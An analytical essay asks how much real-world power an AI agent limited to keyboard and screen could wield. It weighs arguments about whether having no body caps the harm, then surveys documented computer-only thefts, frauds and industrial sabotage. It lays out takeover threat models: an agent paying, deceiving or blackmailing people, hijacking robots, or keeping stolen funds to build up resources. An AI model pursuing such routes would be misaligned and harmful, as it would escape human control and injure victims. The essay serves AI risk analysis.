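# How much real-world power keyboard and screen access alone confers

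## What does it mean to limit an AI agent to a keyboard and screen?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a computer as a person would, reading the screen and typing, clicking or running commands. Someone might ask it to fill in an insurance form, repair a program or book a flight. Writers on AI risk have long disagreed about whether having no body makes such an agent safe. Some hold that software without arms, vehicles or factories of its own can do only limited harm, however clever it becomes. Others answer that much of the world's money, machinery and paperwork already runs through computers, so anyone who operates a computer well enough can reach most of it.

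People have worked remotely by computer for decades, and some have used that access to steal money, break equipment or hold jobs under false names. These documented cases offer evidence about the access itself, without guessing how intelligent future AI systems will be. For years, the debate relied on thought experiments instead.

### From keystrokes to effects

*Efficient GUI Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces (windows, icons and buttons), writes the agent's working cycle in one line:

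$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

Here *g* is the goal the user set, *o* is what the agent observes on the screen at step *t*, and *m* is what it retains from earlier steps. The model, *π*, uses these to assign probabilities to possible next actions, and *a* is the action selected. The action changes the screen, the agent observes the new screen, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of steps.

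An agent limited to a keyboard and screen has a short list of possible actions. *SCALECUA* (2026), a paper on training such agents, lists sixteen for one common test environment. Nine control the mouse, three control the keyboard, one scrolls, and the other three take a screenshot, report the cursor's position or wait. Many agents can also type commands directly to the operating system and read the output as text. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes an agent that switches between commands and clicks within a single task.

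The number of basic actions available to an AI agent is a poor guide to what it can do, much as the number of letters in the alphabet is a poor guide to what a person can write. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a law from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control, which holds that a controller needs at least as many distinguishable responses as its surroundings have states that it must handle. The paper argues that an AI agent's number of responses depends on how freely it can combine and order its tools, so a small flexible set can outdo a large rigid one. The effect of each action also depends on the program that receives it, so pressing Enter on a bank's payment page can move money.

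This dispute is mostly about five uses of a computer. An agent can send people messages asking them to do things, and they may comply. It can move money, because a bank's system treats a valid credential (a password, key or token that a computer accepts as proof of who is acting) as the account holder's own order. It can write and run code, on its own machine or on others. It can operate remote equipment, because computers called industrial control systems run the pumps, valves, breakers and turbines in much of modern industry. It can also hire people and buy goods, and an order placed on a web page can lead a warehouse worker to pack an item and a driver to deliver it. In all five cases, other people or machines, such as a courier or a motor, supply almost all of the physical force.

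Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a similar list in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The "powerful AI" he imagines has all the interfaces available to a person working virtually, and it can use them for tasks including "taking or giving directions to humans, ordering materials, directing experiments."

Tests of these agents mostly measure only what happens on the screen. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast they work, defines a task as an environment with a starting state, a written instruction and a function that checks the result. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare office work, scores them by the state in which they leave a web portal. In a live portal, an office would act on the submitted form, but the benchmark doesn't test that step. A benchmark score therefore measures how well an agent operates the software and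 gives much less information about the effects its actions would have in a real system.

### The claim that having no body sets a ceiling

An actuator is any means by which a system acts on the world, such as a robot arm, a motor or a keyboard. The claim under test concerns physical actuators, the kind that push and lift. Every agent's impact has some limit, so the claim is meaningless unless it specifies one. In its strongest form, the claim is that an agent without physical actuators cannot come close to causing a catastrophe, even with more intelligence, more time or more copies of itself.

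Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who writes the blog Idle Words, gave the claim its best-known example in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence*. He said Stephen Hawking could not get an unwilling cat into a carrier, despite his greater intelligence. Cegłowski argued that an AI would start out in the same position, on a server without a body, and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants." Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* retold the example with approval in June 2026.

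Cegłowski's second example was Einstein's cat. Einstein had a strong body, but Cegłowski thought the cat could still have resisted him, so even an AI with a body might struggle to get its way. This example somewhat undercuts the first. If a body would not help much, the obstacle is the other party's resistance, and the lack of a body explains little.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the fuller case in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023), in the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee accepted that machines might come to outthink people, but he wrote that "you can't control the world without manpower, infrastructure, natural resources," and that a rogue AI would begin with none of them. His example was the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible but could not build one on his own. The work took tens of thousands of people and billions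 of dollars, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided what to do with the finished bombs. Lee also quoted the entrepreneur Anton Troynikov, who said that industry needs actuators of every size, from an oil refinery down to an electron microscope, and that "every one of those tools relies on another layer of tools below them."

Lee accepted that an AI might get people to act for it, but argued that it could not get enough help to do great harm. It might trick a few gullible people out of money or secrets. A large project, though, needs accomplices who will help for months or years and hide it from their families, and Lee doubted that something with no friends and no face could inspire that commitment. He also granted that hackers can do physical damage through computers. An expert gave him three leading examples from the previous fifteen years, and Lee found the list reassuring. He thought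 that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would be a nuisance and not a threat to human existence. Together, those figures imply a thousandfold rise in total damage. That is a large increase, and whether the result would still be a nuisance depends on how much damage the original attacks did, which can be looked up.

According to this reasoning, an agent limited to a keyboard and screen has little impact because large effects in the world require people, machines and materials, and it must rely on others for all of them. Few people will work for it for long or in secret, and the machines it can reach over a network are too few, or too easy for their staff to override.

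### Weaker claims that sound similar

Lee's essay also makes the milder claim that an AI takeover, if it came, would be a "gradual, multi-decade process" with plenty of time to change course. Noah Smith, an economics writer, similarly argues in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026) that AI will for years "need humans as its agents in the physical world," which gives people time to prepare. Both may be right, but a delay doesn't limit how much power AI could eventually gain. Amodei, who expects future systems to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, accepts that the response time of the physical world may hold them back, but he still thinks they are dangerous.

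Smith's essay also revises an argument he made in 2023. He had argued that language models could only talk, so they could destroy humanity only by persuading people to do it or teaching them how. He now says he missed that computer code is also a language, and he is more worried as a result. Models that write and run programs can act without persuading anyone, so an argument about chatbots needs revision before it applies to computer-use agents.

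Other writers argue that an agent without a body would be easier to stop. In 2023 Lee pointed out that data centers need people to fix them, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running. In a later review, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025), he added that a rogue AI would start at a "massive material disadvantage" to governments and large companies, which could also call on their own AI advisers. These are serious points about how a contest would end, but they don't measure the damage an agent could do before then, which could include stealing from the society it depends on.

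Causing human extinction would be much harder than emptying a bank or blacking out a city. Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, wrote in Scientific American in 2025 that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide it, and the ability to keep operating without humans. His team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. An agent could lack two or three of them and still carry out the bank theft or the blackout.

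The last of these related claims is about learning. Sarah Constantin, a writer who has dropped much of her earlier skepticism about machine intelligence, still holds in *Rethinking AI* that mastery of the physical world "must flow through interaction with the physical world." Lee's review similarly argues that progress on hard problems is limited more by slow, error-prone experiments than by brainpower. If so, an agent at a computer could not develop a new weapon by reasoning alone, but it could still misuse equipment that other people had already designed, built and connected.

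### The reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the claim in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They write that an AI that can use the internet directly "can do anything a remote human worker or hacker could do." For physical work, they say, it can get help by paying, blackmailing or tricking people, or just by asking. They add that an AI could take over robots through hacking or deception, and that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology lab.

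Amodei rejects their view that disaster is close to inevitable, but he gives much the same answer here. He calls the lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" to his fears, then replies that AI systems could commandeer self-driving cars and other existing robots, or pay people. He notes that people already do a good deal of work for others they have never met.

The comparison with a remote worker is strong because it assumes no exotic technology, but it conflates access with skill. A login gives an agent the same controls as a human hacker, but the agent may or may not be able to use them as well. Unlike the agent, a remote worker can also walk into a bank with a passport, collect a parcel or meet a partner in person, and some of what looks like computer work may have depended on doing such things.

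Two of the supporting examples are weaker than the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares mention crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, which does show that people can command others while confined. But those men had built their organizations and their reputations for violence in person before they went to prison. The other example is GPT-4o, a chatbot model whose users protested when OpenAI withdrew it. The protests suggest that people can grow attached to an AI, but complaining to a company is easy and needs no secrecy. It is far less than becoming an accomplice in a long and secret project, which Lee doubted an AI could get many people to do.

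The robots raise a different difficulty, because they may move the ceiling on what an agent can do with a keyboard and screen. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI or its users. They also say that a robot body would amplify the harm from an AI that had slipped out of control, but on their account an agent can acquire one through a network. What an agent can do without a body of its own therefore depends partly on how many machines other people have connected to networks, and that number is rising.

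### What cases can settle

Some of these claims rest on argument, and evidence won't settle them. No past case can show whether a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, because nobody has met one, as Lee himself says. The claim that large effects require people and materials is close to a truism, and the claim that an AI as skilled as a remote worker could do the same work is nearly true by definition.

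The dispute is over the steps in between, which are matters of fact. Have people working only through computers emptied accounts, and did they keep the money? Have they broken machinery, and how fast did the staff get it running again? Have strangers done dangerous things for someone they knew only as a name on a screen? Has anyone held real authority in an organization without ever appearing in person? Lee's essay implies that the answers are mostly no, or yes but on a small scale, while Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the answers being yes.

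One large success using only a keyboard and screen shows that such access can confer at least that much power. The absence of a success is weaker evidence of a limit, since perhaps nobody tried, or those who tried were unskilled or afraid of prison.

### Unaided, helped and mixed cases

A computer-only actor is a person, group or AI agent whose own actions in a case all pass through a computer. Cases that look alike from the outside can differ in how much the computer did. In an invented example, somebody abroad wants to spoil the stock of a cold-storage warehouse.

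In an **unaided** case, no one has to act in person on the actor's behalf to produce the result. For example, the actor gets a password, logs in to the building's control system at night and turns the cooling off. The case counts as unaided even if an employee gave the password away by answering a fake email, because answering an email does not require anyone to be in a particular place.

Now suppose that the cooling has no network connection, only a switch on the wall. The actor finds a man through a messaging app, pays him $200 and tells him the job is to test an alarm. The man walks in and turns the switch. This is a **helped** case, in which someone recruited or deceived from a distance does the part that has to be done in person. The man is a facilitator, meaning someone who provides a remote actor with physical help, an address, an identity or a bank account, knowingly or not.

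In a **mixed** case, the actor or the actor's own organization also acts in person. For example, a member of the gang takes a job at the warehouse, spends a month learning the layout and connects the cooling controls to the internet. A colleague abroad then turns them off. The final act looks the same as in the unaided case, and a news report might call both hacking, but here the gang needed someone it could trust inside the building.

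The stock spoils in all three versions. The unaided version helps show whether access to networked machines is enough, and the helped version whether strangers will provide physical help. The mixed version is weak evidence on either question, because an agent with no colleagues physically present could not have done the same. All three leave out the work of the people who keep the power on and the internet running. Every computer-only actor depends on those people, so Lee's point about data centers holds whatever the cases show.

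### Three scales, and three ways to count money

Results also differ in kind. The financial scale measures money. The physical scale measures broken equipment, lost hours of service, injuries and deaths. The organizational scale measures how much of an institution the actor could direct, and for how long. Reading a manager's mail gives the actor a little control, and giving orders that the staff carry out gives much more. Amounts on one scale can't be converted into amounts on another. A theft of $50 million may leave every machine running, while a hospital whose computers stop for a week may lose little money and still put patients in danger.

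The money an actor takes, the money it keeps and the value it destroys should be counted separately. In the warehouse example, the actor might demand a ransom before touching the cooling. The owners pay $300,000 in cryptocurrency, but the actor spoils $4 million of stock anyway. An exchange then freezes $200,000 of the ransom, and a launderer charges $30,000 to clean the rest, which leaves the actor with $70,000.

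The three figures measure different things, and headlines tend to report whichever is largest. The sum taken is how much money the actor could get through theft or extortion with this access. The sum kept is what the actor could then spend on more computers, more helpers or another attempt, so it matters most to the fear that an agent might build up resources. It is often the hardest of the three to find out, because thieves don't report what they keep. Damage is what the victims lost, including repairs and idle days, and it can be enormous even when the actor gained nothing. The claim of a ceiling is about harm, so damage tests it most directly.

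## How much money has been stolen by people using only computers?

On October 29, 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It may be the largest financial theft in history, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). The thieves used computers for every step that Binance has described.

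A cryptocurrency exists only as entries in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. Whoever has the secret key to a holding can sign a transfer. The network then carries out the transfer, usually within minutes, and no bank can cancel it. Exchanges hold customers' coins in wallets, including hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw at any hour.

### Five months to reach Binance's wallets

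The attack began in June with an engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallet software. He used a search engine to look for a developer tool and downloaded a copy that the attackers had tampered with. The attackers had put their copy in an advertisement so that it appeared above the real one, according to a person familiar with the incident cited by The Straits Times. Binance found the infection, gave him a new computer and changed his credentials, but by then the attackers knew his job and who worked with him.

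In September they approached another engineer, who wanted a new job. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) describes this part in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, based on Binance's incident report. Someone posing as a project director at a nonexistent company wrote to him on a recruitment platform. He went through several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, and then downloaded a coding test that contained malicious software.

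On October 20 the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' computers. Nine days later they used one developer's computer and credentials stolen from the other to run a script against the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets.

In four minutes, the attackers took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five Binance hot wallets. They then took bitcoin and other coins, and most of the money was gone in about 20 minutes, according to *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. After an internal alert about large transfers, Binance's staff investigated and suspended withdrawals. Some transfers continued because the attackers had given themselves the power to authorize them, and Binance had to build new procedures to revoke that power. The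 last unauthorized transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group that it calls TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it. Nobody has published a count of the people involved, but they were clearly experienced. Suspected North Korean hackers have taken more than $13 billion in cryptocurrency since 2021, according to a count by the tracing company Chainalysis reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). They also fail often. Binance alone said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026.

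The theft itself was unaided. Two engineers unknowingly let the attackers in, but they did so by downloading files, which they could have done from anywhere, and the "chief executive" appeared only on a video call.

### What the thieves kept

The sum taken is fairly certain. Binance puts it at $6.34 billion, TRM Labs at $6.36 billion and Elliptic, another tracing company, at $6.43 billion. The differences come from how each company values the coins. It is harder to follow what happened to the money afterward, partly because people have used "recovery" to mean several different things.

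About $2.85 billion was out of the thieves' reach within days. Much of this was stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and promises to redeem for a dollar each. The issuer can block its coins wherever they are sent. Tether, the largest issuer, froze stolen coins on one blockchain 37 minutes after they arrived, and its competitor Circle blocked $823 million before the thieves could exchange any of it, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026).

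Frozen money has not necessarily been returned to its owner. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced a suit on November 23 to forfeit over $1.1 billion of the stolen coins. It also credited the government with helping in "the freezing, seizing, and/or the return" of over $2.9 billion, which combines three different outcomes. An independent investigator estimated that only about $32 million had been recovered, roughly half a percent of the total. That money is still in a protected wallet, and only the governing body of the blockchain network Arbitrum can release it.

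Binance's customers got their coins back because Binance bought replacements. Binance (2026) announced on October 31 that it had covered 90 percent of the loss from its emergency fund for users, part of an insurance fund for its futures market, and its own treasury. It reached 100 percent on November 13. The headline *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (Cabral, 2026) can only have meant that Binance had restored its own service and balances, because the thieves had not returned the money.

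Elliptic found $2.35 billion still in addresses linked to the theft as of November 20, mostly in bitcoin and ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, which have no issuer that could freeze them. Subtracting this and the frozen money from Elliptic's total leaves about $1.2 billion, which has presumably moved to exchanges and laundering services. The thieves therefore kept at most about $3.5 billion, before costs. It is unclear how much of that they can spend, since Elliptic had seen few signs of anyone turning the coins into usable cash.

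### Why cryptocurrency allows such large thefts, and what laundering costs

The largest theft before October 2026 was from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, in February 2025. Modern Consensus' *North Korean Hackers ‘Industrialized’ Crypto Theft* gives the loss as $1.5 billion, while Greig reports the FBI's figure as $1.4 billion. The attackers first broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, a company whose software Bybit used to approve transfers from its reserves. Through his computer they altered a web page so that Bybit's managers saw a routine transfer on their screens. When the managers approved it, they signed away control of the wallet that held the funds. The theft came about two and a half weeks after the first known breach.

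Bybit also covered its customers' losses. Two months after the theft, its chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that exchanges and issuers had frozen less than 4 percent of the stolen money, compared with about 45 percent in the Binance case. About 28 percent had become untraceable, and investigators could still trace the rest but not freeze it. The type of coin probably explains most of the difference. The Bybit thieves took ether and tokens tied to it, while much of the money stolen from Binance was in coins that an issuer could freeze. A thief who took only bitcoin and ether from Binance might have kept nearly all of it.

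Cryptocurrency makes such sums possible because exchanges hold billions of dollars controlled by a few keys, and anyone with a valid signature can move the money without another institution's approval. The thief also doesn't need a bank account to receive it, so nobody has to show identification in person. These conditions lead to a few very large thefts and many smaller ones. TRM Labs attributes 100 incidents and $12.8 billion to North Korea since 2017, and five of those incidents account for $9.1 billion. The other 95 average about $39 million each.

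The thieves then have to hide where the coins came from, because every transfer stays visible on the blockchain. They split the money among thousands of new wallets, swap it between cryptocurrencies, and put it through mixing services, which combine many people's coins in one transaction to make it hard to trace whose money went where. *Where Is the $6.3B Stolen From Binance?* (2026), a blog post by the software company iFynx that relays researchers' figures, reports that more than $600 million of the Binance money passed through THORChain, a service that swaps coins between blockchains without a company in the middle. It puts the amount mixed at $342 million.

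Laundering the money takes little human labor. In the first days after the theft, the money moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson described the laundering as "on autopilot," which probably meant ordinary automation under human supervision, not an AI agent. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reports that thieves took about $300 million in April 2026 from Kelp DAO, a financial service that runs on a blockchain, and within days were routing about $175 million of it through such services.

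Mixing fees are small. US prosecutors said Bitcoin Fog, a mixing service that ran for about a decade, charged 2 to 2.5 percent. Turning the coins into cash costs more, because someone has to accept the risk of a freeze or an arrest. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor usually hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers immediately, for a lump sum or a percentage, and that the launderers then bear the whole risk. Nobody has published their rate for the Binance money, but a buyer who might lose all of it to a freeze would surely want a steep discount.

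If Barnhart is right, North Korea may already have been paid, and the wallets investigators are watching may belong to someone else. This is hard to reconcile with Elliptic's finding that 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.2 billion at November prices, had not moved since the day of the theft. A launderer who had paid for those coins would be holding a very large investment, so the thieves may have kept them.

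Thieves who wait to launder stolen money risk having it seized, as happened after the theft from the exchange Bitfinex. In August 2016 a thief took about 120,000 bitcoin, then worth around $70 million. More than five years later, the US government seized most of the coins after tracing them to a New York couple, Heather Morgan and Ilya Lichtenstein, according to Hogan Lovells' *US authorities seize US$3.6 billion in bitcoin*. The price of bitcoin had risen more than sixtyfold by then. Prosecutors at first charged the couple only with laundering, but Lichtenstein later admitted that he had done the hacking himself. He had managed to launder only about a fifth of the money.

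These thefts don't require a human helper until late in the process, when someone exchanges the coins for cash. An actor who can spend cryptocurrency directly, for example to rent servers or pay people who accept it, could delay that exchange or avoid it for part of the money.

### Bangladesh Bank: nearly $1 billion ordered, $81 million paid

The best-known attack on a conventional bank yielded far less than the two largest cryptocurrency thefts. In February 2016, hackers sent 35 payment orders totaling $951 million in the name of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where it kept dollars. US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer over the theft, so the same state may have been behind all three thefts.

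The hackers had prepared for about a year. They got in through emails from a supposed job applicant, then studied how the staff used SWIFT, the network through which banks send one another payment orders. They struck on a Thursday evening, after the staff in Dhaka had left for their Friday and Saturday weekend. By the time the staff returned, New York had closed for the weekend, and the following Monday was a holiday in the Philippines, where most of the successful payments were going. The hackers also disabled a printer whose printouts would have revealed their activity to the staff.

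Four orders, worth $81 million, reached accounts at a branch of a commercial bank in Manila. Another, for $20 million, was on its way to an organization in Sri Lanka when a bank along the route noticed "foundation" misspelled as "fandation," and the money went back. The Federal Reserve Bank held up the remaining 30 orders, worth about $850 million. They drew a closer look because the Manila branch was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" was also the name of an unrelated shipping company under US sanctions on Iran.

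Chance saved most of the money, and the hackers might have taken several times as much if they had chosen a branch on another street. But chance could help only because each order had to pass through other institutions, any of which could refuse it. A thief's bitcoin transfer doesn't go through a clerk who might question a misspelling.

Stealing the $81 million also required people in the Philippines. Someone had opened the Manila accounts nine months earlier with false identity documents. The branch manager, Maia Deguito, released the money after Bangladesh Bank had asked for the payments to be stopped, and a Philippine court convicted her of money laundering in 2019. A remittance company converted dollars into pesos and delivered part of the money in cash. Much of the money then went to casinos, which Philippine money laundering laws did not yet cover, and gamblers played with it for weeks.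 One casino agent returned about $15 million, so the hackers and all their helpers kept at most $66 million between them.

This makes it a helped case, or a mixed one if the people who opened the accounts belonged to the hackers' own organization. An actor with the same access but nobody in Manila would have had a large balance in an account it could not empty.

### Fraud without breaking in

Some thieves steal by email without breaking into a computer system. Between 2013 and 2015 Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, collected over $120 million from Google and Facebook by sending them false invoices. Both companies bought equipment from Quanta Computer, a manufacturer in Taiwan. Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia under the same name and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Google and Facebook then received emails that appeared to come from Quanta, asking them to pay what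 they owed into the new accounts. Facebook paid about $99 million and Google about $23 million. When banks asked about such large transfers, he gave them forged contracts and letters with signatures and company stamps.

Both companies recovered money and he agreed to forfeit $49.7 million, so he kept little. A US court sentenced him to five years in prison in 2019. His fraud shows how much companies will pay in response to a plausible document. The case still counts as mixed, because he used his own legal identity to register the company and open its accounts.

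The fraud against Arup, a British engineering company, was closer to something a computer-only actor could do. In January 2024 a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, requesting a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam until a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues appeared to take part. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation that the fraudsters had made from recordings of the real people. The employee sent about $25.6 million in 15 transfers and discovered the fraud about a week later, after checking with the head office.

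Timothy B. Lee acknowledged that an AI might trick a few gullible people out of money. The Arup employee was not especially gullible and raised the right doubt, but then saw evidence that would once have been good enough to settle it. The thieves had no help with the deception, but somebody had to hold the five Hong Kong bank accounts that received the money, so they almost certainly had help collecting it.

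| Case | Attempted | Taken | Kept | Duration | People | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rimasauskas, 2013–2015 | Unknown | Over $120 million | Probably little | About two years | One convicted; accomplices unnamed | Mixed |
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | $951 million | $81 million | At most $66 million, shared with helpers | About a year | Unknown; helpers included a bank manager and a casino agent | Helped |
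| Arup, 2024 | Unknown | $25.6 million | Unknown | About a week | Unknown | Helped, because of the bank accounts |
| Bybit, 2025 | The contents of one wallet | About $1.5 billion | Over 90 percent, before laundering costs | About two and a half weeks | Unknown | Unaided theft; helpers for cash |
| Binance, 2026 | Unknown | About $6.3 billion | At most $3.5 billion, before laundering costs | Five months | Unknown | Unaided theft; helpers for cash |

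The number of people involved is the weakest column because investigators can rarely fill it in. They see accounts and addresses instead of the people behind them. That number matters a good deal for judging what one agent could do. The cases are also famous ones, so a typical thief can expect to steal less.

### Yearly totals

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints for 2024. Reported losses were $16.6 billion, a third more than the year before and an average of about $19,000 per complaint. Investment fraud, often a stranger's offer to help the victim get rich from cryptocurrency, accounted for about $6.6 billion. Business email compromise, the category that Rimasauskas's invoices belong to, accounted for about $2.8 billion.

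So small frauds against many people brought in more than twice as much in a year as the theft from Binance. They may be the more relevant precedent for an actor that can run many copies of itself, since none of them requires access to a wallet holding billions. The total may be too low, because many victims never report a fraud and the center hears mostly from Americans. But it also includes money that wasn't stolen through a computer alone, since some fraudsters work by telephone and some send a courier to the victim's door to collect cash or gold.

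These frauds depend on bank accounts too, and a quick report can still save the money. The center asks banks to hold suspicious transfers, and in 2024 they froze about two-thirds of the money in the cases where it asked. That is a higher share than in the Binance theft, but it covers only cases that reached the center in time. The totals also leave out salaries that North Korean workers collect under false names and most of the trading losses that insiders have caused.

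Ransomware gangs take less money than their reputation suggests. They lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them, then demand payment in cryptocurrency. Chainalysis counted about $814 million in such payments for 2024, down from $1.25 billion in 2023. The thieves who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 took about $1.5 billion in one day, nearly twice the 2024 ransomware total. Ransomware victims lose much more than the ransoms, mainly because production or services stop while they rebuild their computers.

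Unlike a theft, a ransom also requires the victim to agree to pay. Coveware, which negotiates with the gangs for victims, found that 85 percent of its clients paid in early 2019 and only 25 percent in the last months of 2024. Better backups account for part of the decline, since a company that can restore its own files has less reason to pay.

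## How much physical damage has been done through computer networks?

Ransomware usually stops a factory by disabling the office computers it depends on, without damaging the machinery. To break the machinery, an intruder has to get further into the factory's network and know what to do there.

### How a command reaches a machine

Most industrial sites have at least two networks. The office network carries email, invoices and payroll. The control network links the screens on which operators watch the plant to the controllers, which are small computers wired to the equipment. A controller reads its sensors many times a second and runs a program that uses the readings to start motors, close valves or open breakers. When an operator clicks to start a pump, the click changes a value in the controller, which switches on the pump's motor. A click from another country has the same effect if it comes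 through an account with access to the control network.

The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer security incident teams, describes how wind and solar farms are connected and controlled. Power from the turbines or panels goes to an unstaffed substation, which raises the voltage and feeds the power into the grid. A controller there sends information to the distribution company and carries out its commands, while protection relays cut the circuit if they detect a fault. Maintenance staff log in remotely through a device that is also the site's firewall.

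An intruder who reaches the controllers may still be unable to do much harm. The screens show hundreds of labeled values, and changing most of them causes only a nuisance, such as an alarm or a stopped pump. To destroy equipment, the intruder has to push it into a state that its designers tried to prevent. Some safeguards are in software, such as limits on what an operator may enter, but others work separately. A mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of any command, and many hazardous plants have a second set of controllers used only to shut the process down. Staff may also notice the problem and take over by hand.

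The attackers who struck Poland on December 29, 2025, penetrated deeply into their targets' networks but caused little physical damage. In freezing weather, they hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Each farm's remote-access device was exposed to the internet and required only a password. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to several. The attackers then erased or corrupted the software on controllers, relays and operators' computers.

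The distribution companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, though the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. At the heating plant, where the first signs of an intruder dated from March, security software blocked the program meant to erase the plant's data.

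Wrecked controllers can still be a serious loss. Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026) point out in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* that many plants use models no longer on sale and keep only a few spares. ("OT" is operational technology, which includes industrial control systems.) An attack that ruined most of a plant's controllers could therefore stop production for weeks or months while engineers installed and tested newer ones. That didn't happen in the Polish attack, which they attribute to Russia and class as a near miss.

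### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, intruders attacked three Ukrainian power companies through their computer networks and cut power to about 225,000 customers. At one company, operators watched the pointer on a control room screen move by itself and open one breaker after another. The intruders had sent infected documents to office staff that spring and spent at least six months inside the networks. They also erased the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators could not close the breakers remotely.

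Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power to everyone within about six hours. The control systems took much longer to repair, and the companies were still running some equipment manually months later. Few cases are closer to what a computer-use agent does, because the intruders used a mouse in the operators' own software.

The second attack, in December 2016, used more sophisticated software and caused a shorter blackout. Hackers cut off a transmission substation outside Kyiv for a little over an hour, cutting about a fifth of the city's power. They had again been inside the company's network for months. This time, a program that researchers named Industroyer sent commands directly to the breakers, without anyone moving a mouse pointer.

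Dragos, an industrial security company, later argued that the blackout was meant only as a first step. The attackers had also tried to disable protection relays, which might have left equipment exposed to damage when staff hurried to restore power, but errors in their code made the attempt fail. Dragos inferred the plan from the code, and nobody has confirmed it, but it would explain why the attackers put so much effort into a one-hour blackout.

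The attackers caused both blackouts unaided, but the blackouts ended quickly because the breakers were undamaged and people could go and operate them. Control Global's *There have been many publicly documented control system cyberattacks* also lists a Russian attack that opened breakers in 2022, during the full-scale war.

### Machines that broke

Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of sabotage by computer. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The centrifuges normally spin more than 1,000 times a second. Stuxnet made them spin too fast for about 15 minutes and, weeks later, far too slowly, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. For months, the staff replaced broken centrifuges without knowing the cause.

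Journalists and researchers widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Its makers had begun work by about 2005 and reportedly tested it on real centrifuges. Stuxnet is only partly an example of damage done through computer networks, because the control network at Natanz had no internet connection. Somebody had to carry the program in or infect a computer that a contractor would bring. Journalists have reported that Dutch intelligence recruited an engineer who had access to the plant.

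Iran replaced the centrifuges within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Ginter and colleagues estimate that the attack cost $2 billion to $3 billion, which presumably includes the delay to the nuclear program as well as the machines.

Triton was potentially more dangerous but broke nothing. Its operators had probably been inside the network of a Saudi petrochemical plant since 2014. By 2017 they had reached its safety controllers, the separate computers that stop the process when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. With the controllers disabled, a later fault or a deliberate change could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas. But the attackers' program twice triggered an error in the controllers, which shut the plant down as designed. The second shutdown, in August 2017, led investigators to discover the intrusion. Nobody was hurt, and the stoppages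 apparently lasted days. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute.

In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had attacked three Iranian steel companies. It published what looked like security camera footage from one of them, Khuzestan Steel, in which workers leave the area before a machine spills molten steel and a fire starts. The group said it had timed the attack to avoid hurting anyone. The company said it had prevented damage to production, which seems inconsistent with the video, and no independent inspection has established how much broke or how long repairs took. It is also unclear how the group prepared. It probably had no help from anyone inside the works, since there is no public evidence of any, but these uncertainties make the attack weak evidence.

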